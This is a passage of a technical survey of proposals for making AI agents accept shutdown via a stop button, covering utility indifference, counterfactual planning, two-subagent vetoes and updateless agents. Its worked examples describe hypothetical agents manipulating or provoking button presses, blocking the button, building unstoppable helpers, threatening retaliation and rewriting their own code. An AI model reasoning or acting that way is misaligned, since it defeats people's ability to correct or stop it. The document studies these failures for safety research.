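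To find out what such an agent would believe, Soares replaced the interventions with coins. One coin sets people's attitude at the start, a second coin resets it later, and only the second determines which goal counts. Suppose the agent believes that the chance that the second toss is still to come halves every year. After three days, the chance that it has happened is about 0.6%, so an attempt to press the button is almost no evidence about which goal will count, and the agent resists. After twenty years, the agent would treat the same attempt as nearly conclusive evidence. Soares fixed this by letting s cover every history in which somebody tries to press the button at any time, and f only those in which nobody ever does, so that a single attempt settles which of the two holds.

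Soares thought that the agent might still frighten people to get the answer sooner. The author replied that frightened people might hide their intentions, and that the agent would learn more by keeping the button within easy reach. Soares ended up with his own version, in which the agent is certain that people's desire to shut it down follows a random course that it can't affect, and it should shut down if that desire ever crosses a threshold. He couldn't find a flaw in this within thirty seconds and counted that as progress. But the author pointed out that if the desire keeps changing at random forever, it will almost certainly cross the threshold at some point, so the agent might as well press the button at once.

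They never agreed on whether training could give an agent this belief. Soares argued that intelligence generalises beyond what training rewards. Evolution never directly favoured inventing condoms, but it favoured general problem-solving and a liking for sex, and people put the two together. In the same way, an agent that is good at science will learn that physics explains everything it has seen except a strange force acting on human minds. Outside training, it will find no such force. Because its utility depends on which way the force is pushing, it will then have no defined goal, and it may protect itself until the force reappears. Soares distrusted any design that requires the agent never to discover a true fact.

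The author expected a neural network to be less likely to look for an explanation. If every training episode contradicts the general rule about how people respond, the network will simply learn an exception. A stop button also gives the agent little time to gather evidence that people are reacting to its behaviour, because it shuts down as soon as they turn against it.

That last argument works only if the agent's evidence comes mainly from people trying to stop it. An agent that has learned from other evidence how people respond to threats could predict that a frightening act would send them to the button. The author's case therefore depends on the network keeping its exception separate from its general knowledge of people, and neither side offered an experiment.

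Soares concluded that the proposal had "the core of a good idea in it". He compared it with a design his group already knew, in which a hidden variable decides whether the agent should shut down. In the older design, the agent doesn't treat the button as evidence about the variable but still switches to the shutdown goal when it sees a press. In the new one, the agent does treat the button as evidence, and assumes only that its actions can't affect the variable. This gives it a reason to keep the button, but it relies on a larger falsehood. Anyone could win money from it by betting that people will want to stop it once it starts acting frighteningly.

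### Instructions that continue after the first

A few weeks later, the same author published *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, which accepts much of Soares's argument when applied to anything more complicated than a stop button. The post's example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, designers pick a dish and make the simulated guests ask for it at random times, giving random reasons. The AI earns a reward if the guests get that dish. It learns to listen to the guests because what they say is its only evidence about which dish was picked.

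Real guests respond to what the AI suggests. If it proposes something they consider unethical, they object straight away. One objection might be a coincidence, but after several, the AI has good reason to think its suggestions are causing them. The objections are then no longer evidence about a dish chosen in advance, and the AI has no reason to respect them.

Training does little to prevent this. Suppose an objection follows a suggestion by chance one time in ten in the simulated episodes. Five in a row then happen once in 100,000 tries. A policy that starts to ignore the guests after five such coincidences loses almost nothing in training, but with real guests it could reach that point in an afternoon. The post concludes that real events should not look like astronomical coincidences by the standards of the training episodes.

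Its author considered training for the worst case instead of the average, but expected the worst cases to be too extreme to help. Making the simulated people more realistic would mean letting the agent influence when they react, which the author called "an absolute no-go". A commenter on the post suggests letting people's simulated behaviour depend on the agent's policy, but having the agent treat that behaviour as fixed when improving its policy. A stable policy would then be the best response to the behaviour it produces, which is the condition Taylor used to factor out the button. The commenter warns that the process might cycle without reaching a stable policy.

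### Planning in an edited model

Soares's objection applies to agents that acquire the false assumption through training. Holtman's counterfactual planning (2021) keeps the assumption out of the agent's beliefs. The agent learns a model of the real world, and the design specifies how to edit that model. The agent finds the action that scores best in the edited model and performs it in the real world. Its learned model can include the fact that people react to what it does, so discovering this doesn't stop the design from working.

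One of Holtman's agents has an input terminal through which people can replace its goal while it runs. In the edited model, the goal stays the same, so the agent has no direct incentive to influence how people will change it. As with an intervention, it matters where the edit is made. If the edit fixes the goal regardless of what happens to the terminal, the terminal has no value in the edited model except for its parts.

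Holtman also suggests dividing the supervisors into two groups that never talk to each other. One gives the agent feedback, which becomes its reward, while the other just watches, ready to press an emergency stop button. The agent may deceive or wear down the people who supply its reward, but it has no direct incentive to manipulate the people at the button.

The method requires designers to find the right event in a model that the agent has learned for itself. A commenter on Holtman's earlier work objected that nobody knows how to do this reliably. This presumably gets harder as the edit moves from the signal to the person, because a wish to press the button is harder to identify in a model than the value of an input. *Stop button* suggests that intervening on people's behaviour would make the agent more helpful in carrying out a shutdown than Holtman's edits to the physical world would,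 but more likely to fail in situations unlike its training.

### People who don't know that they should press

Even an agent that protects every step from the wish to the shutdown has no reason to help people form the right wish. Carey and Everitt call people vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever they should. In symbols, where U is the human's utility, they are vigilant if

E[U | what they can see] < E[U if the agent stops | what they can see]

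always leads them to ask. They may also ask more often than necessary, so somebody who presses the button every time is vigilant too.

Carey and Everitt report that causal indifference gives an agent no incentive to inform people properly, and their Appendix F gives a formal example of how the method can fail. The running example shows why the incentive is missing. Suppose writing honest progress reports lowers U_N from 10 to 9.9. The agent's score then falls from 7.5 to 7.45. Because the reports can only affect whether people press the button, the agent gets nothing in return and doesn't write them.

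The people may lose far more than the agent saves. Suppose the work is worth 10 to them if it goes well, which happens 60% of the time, −20 if it goes badly, and 0 if they stop it. With reports, they stop the agent only when the work is going badly, so they expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. Without reports, letting it continue is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a vigilant person would have to press the button every time and give up all the good work. Someone who wrongly assumed that all was well would let the agent run and lose 2 on average.

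Vigilance and obedience are not enough, because an agent can make itself indispensable. If switching it off would cause a disaster, even a vigilant person need not ask for shutdown. Carey and Everitt therefore also require the agent to be cautious, meaning that people can stop it at any time without expecting to end up worse off than some neutral level. They prove that an agent that obeys, keeps people vigilant and is cautious benefits people on average. Such an agent may still manipulate people in other ways if it does enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power.

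They propose constraining the agent to pursue its goal only through plans that satisfy all three properties. Such an agent would write the reports if people needed them to stay vigilant. But to check whether people are asking for shutdown when they should, it needs their utility function, which specifies how good or bad each outcome is for them. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could supply this function could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less use for a button. They suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and tools that detect lying, but expect some existing methods to fall short because the guarantee requires people to be vigilant with probability one.

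## Two subagents with opposite assumptions about the button

Causal indifference adds U_N and U_S in one score, so a large enough gain for the normal goal can outweigh any loss in safe shutdown. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) instead give each term to its own subagent, a goal-directed part of the agent, and let either subagent block an action. Their forum post addresses only the three-step model of "Corrigibility". They want an agent that obeys the button, doesn't manipulate it, and builds only helpers that behave the same way, including when they build helpers of their own.

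The normal subagent maximises

E[U_N | do(unpressed), observations],

and the shutdown subagent maximises

E[U_S | do(pressed), observations].

Each subagent acts as though the button were certain to end up in the state that suits it, whatever happens beforehand. Both subagents must agree on every action, and if either vetoes one, the agent takes a default action that the designers chose in advance. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both subagents reason well, can make binding contracts with each other, and can each do better than the default.

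Vetoes alone would not be enough to stop the agent from manipulating the button. *Why Not Subagents?*, an earlier post, argues that parts of a system with conflicting preferences tend to make contracts that settle their disagreements. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes how an agent can then manipulate the button without changing the overall chance of a press. Suppose the work will be worth 10 or 4, with equal chances, and people press the button only in the case worth 10, because it alarms them. The agent can make them press only in the case worth 4 instead. If both subagents have accurate beliefs and shutdown is equally good in both cases, the shutdown subagent has no objection. The normal subagent's expectation rises from 0.5 × 4 = 2 to 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent makes the swap. With the opposite assumptions, the normal subagent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 either way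 and has no reason to propose the swap.

### Betting all later control on the button

Wentworth and Lorell first claim that the subagents will bet all their later influence on the state of the button. The normal subagent gets full control of the second action if nobody presses the button, and the shutdown subagent gets it if somebody does. Each gives up control only in a case it treats as impossible. Suppose continuing is worth 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S, while stopping is worth 0 under U_N and 5 under U_S.

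| Who controls the second action | Normal subagent expects | Shutdown subagent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever subagent the button favours | 10 | 5 |
| The winner of a coin toss | 5 | 2.5 |
| Always the normal subagent | 10 | 0 |
| Always the shutdown subagent | 0 | 5 |

Only the bet on the button gives both subagents the most they can get, so the agent keeps working if nobody presses the button and shuts down if somebody does. In the comments, a defender of the proposal calls the bet a "free move" and argues that once it is in place, any further deal has to look good to both subagents.

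The bet also makes both subagents want an accurate reading of the button. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the normal subagent expects 9 and the shutdown subagent expects 4.5, so both favour repairing it. The defender made this point in reply to a commenter who feared that the agent would tamper with the signal or spread copies of itself that the button couldn't stop. The agent may well copy itself, but both subagents want every copy to read the button correctly.

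This answer works if the intervention is on the button. The commenter had also considered an intervention on the signal. Neither subagent would then mind a copy without a receiver, since both would assume that the signal arrives anyway. It is unclear from the thread which version is meant. Elsewhere in the thread, the defender agreed that the shutdown subagent wouldn't veto removing the button, which is true only if the intervention is on the signal. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to make the subagents and the operators agree on what "pressed" means, especially as the agent learns new ways of describing the world.

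### A minimum for each goal

Their second claim is that the first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. Suppose the default is to stand idle, which is worth 2 under U_N and 4 under U_S.

| First move | U_N, button held up | U_S, button held down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 2 | 4 | Default |
| Work | 10 | 5 | Better than the default for both |
| Block the button | 9 | 5 | Acceptable, but working is better |
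| Provoke a press | 9 | 5 | Acceptable, but working is better |
| Build an unstoppable helper | 11 | 0 | The shutdown subagent vetoes it |

Under the weighted sum, the agent built the helper at q = 0.9, and also at q = 0.5 if the helper raised U_N to 20. With two subagents, the shutdown subagent would veto the helper even if it were worth 1,000 under U_N.

However, the subagents compare expected values, so the veto does not rule out a lottery that sometimes builds the helper. If the agent works with probability 0.8 and builds the helper with probability 0.2, U_S averages 0.8 × 5 = 4, the same as the default, while U_N rises to 10.2. The shutdown subagent loses nothing by accepting, even though the lottery may produce a machine that nobody can stop. The subagents would settle on this lottery only if the normal subagent could keep nearly all the gains from their agreement. Wentworth and Lorell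 suggest giving the normal subagent most of the bargaining power, so that people can see how the system behaves when it mostly pursues U_N.

One commenter thought that Holtman's correction to the compensation formula already dealt with helpers. The proposal's defender disagreed and suggested a test based on Holtman's car factory, in which the agent's only choice is between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars after a press. The defender predicted that Holtman's agent would choose the first machine, because before a press the agent plans as if the normal goal would continue. The defender was less sure about the version with Holtman's added penalty. In the two-subagent design, the shutdown subagent supposes that somebody presses the button, so it vetoes the first machine if the default is better for U_S.

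Another commenter worried that the vetoes would rule out long-term investment. Suppose standing idle yields 0 at every step, while an investment yields -1 at the first step and 10 at each later one. A subagent sure that shutdown will come at the second step might see only the loss. The reply was that these gains and losses are in U_N, and the shutdown subagent may be indifferent to them. That answers the example as stated, but some investments also make shutdown harder. Stopping safely is easier on an empty field than on a building site full of heavy machines, so a shutdown subagent could veto the building site.

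### Choosing the default action

The default therefore matters, and Wentworth and Lorell consider choosing it the most important problem their proposal adds. The obvious default, doing nothing, can fail because an idle machine is already close to being shut down. If standing idle were worth 6 under U_S instead of 4, the shutdown subagent would veto working, which is worth only 5. If standing idle were worth 0, the shutdown subagent would have no reason to veto the helper. In this example, the default has to be worth more than 0 and no more than 5 under U_S. The default also has to be acceptable to people, because the agent falls back on it whenever the subagents fail to agree.

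A commenter asked whether designers could add an action that does nothing and gives the shutdown subagent a bonus of 1. Idleness is worth 6 under U_S, so the bonus action is worth 7. The subagents could then agree to do nothing half the time, taking the bonus, and work the other half, since 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.

A larger bonus reduces the idle time but weakens the veto. With a bonus of 99, the agent could take the bonus action 6% of the time and build the unstoppable helper the other 94%. U_S would average 0.06 × 105 = 6.3, which is above the default. U_N would average 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 11 = 10.46. Working 99% of the time would also satisfy the shutdown subagent, but U_N would average only 9.92. Another commenter expected that choosing a default would be about as hard as the original problem.

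### Does either subagent want to influence the button?

Wentworth and Lorell's third claim, in which they have the least confidence, is that the agent won't try to influence the button. A commenter disputed it with the example of a lottery that the agent has been entered in. If the agent wins, it gets many paperclips and becomes harder to shut down. The commenter reduced this to three equally likely cases:

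| Case | U_N | U_S |
|---|---|---|
| People press the button | 0 | 0 |
| People leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| The agent controls the button | 6 | −6 |

The subagents have to agree in advance on what the agent will do in the third case. Suppose first that they condition on the button. If the plan is to press, the button is unpressed only in the second case, so the normal subagent expects 0. It is pressed in the first and third cases, so the shutdown subagent expects (0 − 6) / 2 = −3. If the plan is not to press, the button is unpressed in the second and third cases, so the normal subagent expects (0 + 6) / 2 = 3. The shutdown subagent then expects 0, because the button is pressed only in the first case.

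Both subagents therefore prefer not to press, and they agree to manage the news even though their goals conflict. Of the cases each one counts, the normal subagent wants a very good one and the shutdown subagent wants a very bad one.

With interventions, both subagents keep all three cases. The normal subagent holds the button up and expects (0 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 2, while the shutdown subagent holds it down and expects (0 + 0 − 6) / 3 = −2.

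| Plan for the third case | Conditioning: U_N, U_S | Intervention: U_N, U_S |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0, −3 | 2, −2 |
| Don't press | 3, 0 | 2, −2 |

The plan no longer matters to either subagent, assuming the values 6 and −6 don't depend on the button. The commenter agreed that the objection had relied on conditioning.

Wentworth and Lorell doubt the third claim for a different reason. They think the agent might make bets with outsiders whose beliefs are accurate. For example, an outsider pays the agent 1 unit of U_N for a promise of 50 units if somebody presses the button. The normal subagent accepts because it assumes that nobody will, and the shutdown subagent doesn't object if it has no use for the resources. The outsider now profits if the button is pressed. Raising the probability of a press from 0.4 to 0.9 is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 units to the outsider, who therefore gains by paying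 the agent 2 more units to provoke one. Provoking a press costs the agent 1 unit, and neither subagent thinks that doing so will affect the button, so they both agree.

The design also inherits the weaknesses of causal decision theory when somebody can predict or simulate the agent. One suggested fix is to intervene on every simulated copy of the button as well.

### No reason to keep the operators alive

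The commenter who had proposed the three cases then raised another problem. The button matters a great deal to both subagents, but neither cares whether people can reach it. They might lock it in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could cut its wires or stand between it and the camera.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent has no reason to protect the people who operate the button. If a plan kills the operators as a side effect, raises U_N from 10 to 10.1 and leaves U_S at 5, both subagents approve it. The shutdown subagent would veto the plan only if U_S penalized the deaths heavily enough to put the plan's score below the default's. Designers would then have to specify which harms a safe shutdown must avoid, but the proposal takes U_S as given.

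### A subagent that bets on true beliefs

The commenter jessicata pointed out that this agent, too, would lose bets by treating the button as independent of the person pressing it. The reply was that some inefficiency may be acceptable in a corrigible agent, and that a third subagent might reduce it. This subagent would not care what the agent does and would use the unedited model of the world to make money in the subagents' internal betting market.

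Suppose the subagents trade claims that each pay 1 unit if the button is pressed. The normal subagent thinks these claims are worthless, and the shutdown subagent thinks they are certain to pay. If the normal subagent holds nine tenths of the influence and both stake everything, a claim costs about 0.1. A third subagent that knows the true probability of a press is 0.4 will buy claims and push the price towards 0.4. It would also bet against the others whenever they expected the hand and the button not to match. With enough money, it could keep the agent's prices close to the true probabilities.

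The third subagent wants to make money, so it can't be wholly indifferent to actions that affect its bets. If it holds ten claims, raising the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.9 earns it 5 units. Unlike the other two, it knows that people can be provoked into pressing the button. If it could pay for actions, it could compensate the normal subagent for the 1 unit lost to a provocation, and the shutdown subagent would not object. Designers would have to prevent it from proposing or paying for actions while still letting its bets correct the prices. The person who suggested the third subagent had no good argument either way on whether it would lead the agent to influence the button.

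### Threats and attacks between subagents

The subagents can also use their vetoes to threaten each other. If the shutdown subagent vetoes the work, the normal subagent loses 8, getting 2 instead of 10, while the shutdown subagent loses only 1. The shutdown subagent could therefore insist that the agent spend much of its time rehearsing a shutdown, which lowers U_N to 6 and raises U_S to 6. The normal subagent would still be better off than under the default. A commenter used this kind of threat to question whether designers can allocate bargaining power at all when every subagent has a veto. The commenter considered allocating computing power instead, making some vetoes fail at random, or giving the subagents beliefs that make threats look unwise, but saw problems with each.

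Another commenter expected the subagents to try to destroy each other before anyone presses the button. Each would gain little by this, because the bet on later control already leaves each expecting full control of the second action. The normal subagent could build the helper and get 11 instead of 10, and the shutdown subagent could rehearse and get 6 instead of 5. But if the normal subagent succeeded, no part of the agent might be left to carry out a shutdown. The commenter also doubted that the balance would last if one subagent became much smarter than the other. Wentworth and Lorell list subagents escaping the negotiation among the problems they don't address.

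### A button that people can press at any time

For a button that people can press at any time, the design needs one subagent for each moment at which the first press could come, and one more for the case where it never comes. The subagent for time T maximises

E[U_S | do(unpressed before T, pressed at T)],

and the last one maximises E[U_N | do(never pressed)]. They again stake their influence on what happens. Each time people leave the button alone, the subagent that expected a press at that moment loses its stake, and when they do press, the subagent for that moment takes control.

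Carey and Everitt instead treat each time step as a separate shutdown problem, in which everything the agent did earlier counts as its first decision.

One commenter feared that the subagents would agree on a contract that depends only on the first round. They would build a helper that pursues U_N forever if nobody presses the button in that round, and U_S if somebody does. With only two subagents, both would accept, because each expects the first-round outcome that favors it. If nobody pressed, the helper would have no further use for the button and would eventually destroy it. Another participant replied that the two-subagent version was meant for cases with only one opportunity to press.

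The extended design blocks this contract as long as the default is better for the later subagents. The subagent for round three assumes that people first press the button in that round. It expects the helper to ignore that press, so it vetoes the contract.

Blocking such contracts requires many vetoes. A button that could be pressed at 1,000 possible times needs 1,001 subagents. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of vetoing a good action, the action would survive only about 37% of the time. A commenter who thought the proposal might solve the shutdown problem argued that, because of this, it would not extend to alignment in general. Another replied that subagents for neighbouring moments want nearly the same things, so their vetoes would tend to coincide, but was unsure whether the guarantee against manipulation would hold in continuous time.

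The first commenter accepted this for a button but not for general instructions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that designers could use the same approach for any interface through which people direct an agent, with one subagent for each possible sequence of instructions. Ten possible instructions at each of five steps would require 100,000 subagents. A subagent for building a fusion power plant and one for baking a chocolate cake would have no reason to agree.

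### What the subagents add to a weighted sum

If the subagents can use lotteries, any agreement in which neither can do better without the other doing worse also maximises the weighted sum used in causal indifference, for some value of q. Bargaining therefore determines q, which the designers of a causally indifferent agent have to choose themselves. The proposal's defender similarly argued in the comments that the combined agent's apparent probability of a press mostly reflects the subagents' bargaining power, not evidence about the button.

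The veto adds a minimum for each term. In the lottery that builds the helper one time in five, the weight is q = 5/6, which gives working and building the helper the same weighted sum. The minimum for U_S stops the subagents from building it more often. But a minimum also rules out good trades, such as a plan worth 1,000 under U_N and 3.9 under U_S, because the default is worth 4 under U_S.

One commenter asked why the design needs subagents. A single agent could consider only actions that are at least as good as the default for both expectations, and choose the best of them. If the designers rule out lotteries and have the agent maximise U_N among those actions, it does its work in the running example, without negotiation or threats. It would need another rule to maximise U_S after a press, because otherwise it could choose any shutdown worth at least 4. The single agent keeps the main advantage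 over a weighted sum, but designers still have to choose a default.

No direct extension or test of the two-subagent design seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Hudson's transformed reward serves similar aims with a single agent, and it can work with model-free training, in which an agent learns which actions lead to high reward without building a model of the world. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents need a model in which they can intervene on the button.

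A designer who checks separately that each helper obeys could still end up with a group that doesn't. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group when they respond strategically to one another. Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown subagent judges the expected outcome of the whole plan, so it could veto a plan involving such a group, but only if it foresaw how the helpers would behave together.

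## Updateless agents and whether the assumption lasts

Wentworth and Lorell's two subagents agree at the start on what the agent will do in each state of the button, and a contract binds them to that agreement. An agent can also commit without bargaining, by choosing one complete plan based on its starting beliefs and following it whatever it later observes. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. The idea matters here because an agent that treats the button as beyond its influence may later be able to rewrite its own code or build a successor that doesn't make that assumption.

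Nobody seems to have published a full application of updateless choice to the shutdown button. *Forum Digest* (2015) lists the posts on corrigibility and related ideas that had appeared on an agent foundations research forum by March of that year. None of its four entries under corrigibility and utility indifference takes this approach. The argument therefore has to draw on Taylor's die, some work by Armstrong on compensation, and a few remarks in comment threads, all of which came later.

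### Choosing a plan before seeing anything

A policy is a plan that gives an action for every possible observation. Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells the agent to follow the policy π that maximises

Σ P(h | π) × U(h),

where h runs over all the ways history might go, U(h) is the utility of a history, and P is the agent's probability before it has observed anything. An ordinary agent revises its probabilities after each observation and then looks for the best next action. An updateless agent does whatever its policy prescribes for that observation.

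Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed updateless decision theory for a program that knows its own source code. His first version chose an output separately for each input the program might receive. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formally restates that version and Dai's improved one, UDT1.1, which chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once.

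The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a forum post by Vladimir Nesov. Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. An agent that updates on this refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, so an updateless agent pays.

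The agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, somebody draws balls from an urn of five red and five white ones, and the agent has to state the probability that each ball will be red. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, just as ordinary Bayesian updating would. Similarly, a policy can have the agent work until somebody presses the button and then shut down. Whether the best policy includes this behavior depends on the utility function.

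### Updateless pursuit of the normal goal

If U_N is the agent's only goal, such an instruction is of no use to it. Suppose finished work is worth 10 and a button press stops the agent, leaving it with 0.

| Policy | Chance of a press | Expected U_N |
|---|---|---|
| Work and allow a press | 0.4 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Block the button, then work | 0.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Work and threaten to retaliate after a press | 0.01 | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 = 9.85 |

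The last policy assumes that the agent would lose 5 units of its own goal by retaliating and that the threat frightens people into almost never pressing the button. An agent that updates would abandon the threat after a press, because −5 is worse than 0, and people who understood this could ignore the threat. An updateless agent would carry it out. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki article, gives the example of Alice, who says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If she follows causal decision theory, she will let it go once he has stolen a small amount. So updatelessness doesn't make an agent obedient, and it can make the agent's threats to resist more credible.

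A commenter on Dai's post suggested that the program should instead do what its creator would have written in a giant table of optimal outputs. For the input "pressed", the creator of a shutdown agent would presumably have written "shut down". Another commenter replied that human preferences are too large and too poorly understood for anyone to enter into a machine.

### Two kinds of world with fixed weights

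UDT is more useful once the goal includes shutdown. Taylor's utility function counts only the rare worlds in which the die's mechanism jams or presses the button. It puts weight q on U_N in the jammed worlds and weight 1 − q on U_S in the pressed ones. A policy's response to a press can affect its score only in worlds where a press occurs. At q = 1/2, working until a press and then stopping scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, while continuing to work after a press scores 5.

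The agent therefore learns from a press which kind of world it is in, as far as its goal is concerned, and has no reason to revise the goal. The utility function does not change after the press, and nobody has to recalculate a compensation.

An agent that updated on the press would also shut down, but the two agents behave differently if somebody can predict what they would do. Suppose that in the jammed worlds a rival machine gives the agent 6 extra units of U_N if it predicts that the agent would carry on working after a press. A policy of carrying on now scores 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8, which beats 7.5, so the updateless agent ignores the button for the same reason that it hands Omega $100. The agent that updates knows after a press that it can't be in a jammed world, so it shuts down. The rival would also rarely have to keep its promise, since the mechanism might jam the button only one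 time in a million. Designers may want an agent that keeps to its starting view about coin tosses, but not one that disobeys in a world where people have pressed the button in order to gain benefits in a world where they haven't.

The die also has to stay hidden from the agent. An agent that could look at it would build the unstoppable helper after seeing that the button was jammed, for 11 units of U_N, and rehearse its shutdown after seeing that the mechanism would press, for 6 units of U_S. That averages 8.5 instead of the 7.5 it would get without looking, so the agent would give up as much as 1 unit to look. It would almost always find that the die had done nothing. All outcomes would then be worth zero to it, so it would have no reason to work or to shut down. Being updateless wouldn't help, because what the agent does after that discovery has no effect on the worlds it cares about.

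The assumption is very durable as long as the die stays hidden. Repeated losses usually correct a false belief, but these weights are part of the agent's goal, so losses don't change them. An agent that had lost the bet on hand and signal a thousand times would accept it again, and would want its successors to do the same. *Forum Digest* reports that Fallenstein reached a similar conclusion about Armstrong's original indifference scheme, which relies on a random event. The scheme avoids the lottery trick, but it still effectively shifts the agent's probabilities and leads the agent to do "stupid things". In Fallenstein's example, the shutdown signal almost always gets through, but the agent plans as if it never will and loses everything it owns by betting that it won't.

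### Applying the supposition to actions or to policies

A commenter on tailcalled's *Stop button* worried that an agent told to suppose that nobody presses the button would keep supposing this after somebody had pressed it. In reply, tailcalled said that the intervention applies to the whole policy. Training would maximise E[U | do(policy)], not E[U | do(action)] at each step.

For example, suppose an agent uses causal indifference with q = 1/2. Carrying on is worth 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S, while stopping is worth 0 under U_N and 5 under U_S. Somebody has just pressed the button. If the agent applies the rule again to choose its next action, it still supposes that the button is up in one calculation and down in the other. Carrying on scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and stopping scores 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the agent carries on despite the press.

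If the agent applies the rule once, to complete policies, the action its policy specifies for a press affects only the U_S term, so stopping adds 2.5 with no loss elsewhere. A causally indifferent agent therefore needs to evaluate whole policies, or at least to stop supposing the button is in the opposite state once it has seen the button.

### Would the agent rewrite itself?

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its decision rule when offered the chance to change it, and would give the same rule to a successor. A paperclip maximiser with an added shutdown routine fails this test. In Arbital's contrasting example, the agent's utility function itself favours shutting down after the button is pressed, so we would expect the agent to write a shutdown routine into its own code if it found none there.

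But an agent with a constant goal can still want to change its decision rule. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict its behaviour. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, an agent that follows causal decision theory pays, because $100 million is the smaller loss. If it had known that the researcher was about to obtain its code, it would have paid for a modification that made it refuse.

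The agent wants money on both occasions, but it compares different possibilities each time. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method for constructing counterfactuals. An agent whose target will change has a reason, judged by its present target, to prevent the change.

The weights on the button's states are part of this target, which is a problem for any agent that is supposed to heed warnings. In the paperclip and staple game, a coin flip determines whether the button is pressed. A paperclip earns 3 if it is pressed, and a staple earns 2 if it isn't. An agent built to shift all its weight to "pressed" after heads and to "unpressed" after tails makes a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, and earns 2.5 on average.

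Before the toss, this version still gives each state of the button a weight of one half and treats the coin as independent of it. On those assumptions, as before, its future behaviour is worth only 1.25, whereas always making a paperclip is worth 1.5. Given the chance, it would rewrite itself to ignore the coin. If a staple were worth only 1, heeding the coin would score 1 and the gap would double. Taylor probably meant this version when, according to a participant in the discussion, she mentioned one that heeds warnings but is not reflectively consistent, though the participant gave no details of it.

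The crane from the same discussion of ignored warnings shows how such an agent might try to avoid its own later behaviour. At the starting weight of q = 0.7, securing the load loses 0.5 units on balance. If a hand appears on the button 40% of the time, a crane that secures the load whenever it sees a hand there expects to lose 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units through its future caution. It would give up as much as 0.2 units to delete that caution. If it couldn't edit its code, it might cover its own camera or persuade people to keep their hands out of sight.

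An agent can also remove a dangerous response by rewriting itself. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.6 on the unpressed case and recalculates after each message from its supervisors. Half the time, a friendly message will raise the weight to 0.9, and building the unstoppable helper will then score 9.9 against 9.5 for working. Under the starting weights, building the helper scores 6.6 and working scores 8. Building it after a friendly message would therefore lower the average score by 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, so the agent would rewrite itself never to build it.

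An agent that chose its policy once, from its starting weights, would have no reason to rewrite it later in either case. It would not build the helper, and it would leave the crane's load hanging. Taylor's method of factoring out the button already compares whole policies, which is why its stable answer in the coin game is to make a paperclip every time. Conditioning would make following the coin worth 2.5 from the start, so the agent would not want to rewrite its policy, but it would also bring back the incentive to manage the news.

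Designers also cannot rely on the agent to repair a faulty rule. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that follows causal decision theory and can modify itself will switch to a rule that permanently serves the standard it held when it made the change. Someone who had obtained its original code before the change could still blackmail it. A causally indifferent agent that modified itself would similarly make permanent its mistaken view of how pressing the button relates to the signal.

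Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents keep their properties over time, which researchers call tiling. Earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can trust its own proofs. Demski and his co-authors instead sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. Such results would help designers whose agent already had the right rule, but a rule that ignores warnings can persist just as well.

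### Successors with better forecasts

Compensation creates another problem for successors, because it puts one agent's forecasts into the utility function. In the 2014 comment thread, Soares called this dependence in his formula "weird/brittle". He thought that another agent maximising the same function, with the first agent's expectations still in it, would probably exploit any errors it knew of in those expectations.

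Under his formula, which adds the expected value of whichever goal doesn't apply, ordinary work is worth 15 with or without a press. But the first agent could expect a project to yield 20 units of U_N when its better-informed successor knows that it will yield 2. Without a press, the project is worth 2 + 5 = 7 to the successor. With a press, it is worth 5 + 20 = 25, because the formula still uses the first agent's forecast. The successor therefore starts the bad project and gets somebody to press the button, although the formula was meant to remove any motive to cause a press.

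Letting each agent use its own current forecasts solves that problem but creates another. *Double Corrigibility*, a 2016 post by Armstrong, considers an agent whose compensation is computed when its goal changes. This agent is indifferent to a change in its utility function but not to a change in the part of it that forms expectations. Suppose a press is coming, work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 5, so the compensation is 5. If the agent first replaces its forecasting module with one that estimates the value of continued work at 100, the compensation becomes 95 and the total rises from 10 to 100. The agent can foresee this while its forecasts are still accurate, so it has a reason to make itself wildly optimistic. *Example of double indifference* works through a similar case, in which the agent can swap modules shortly before somebody changes its goal.

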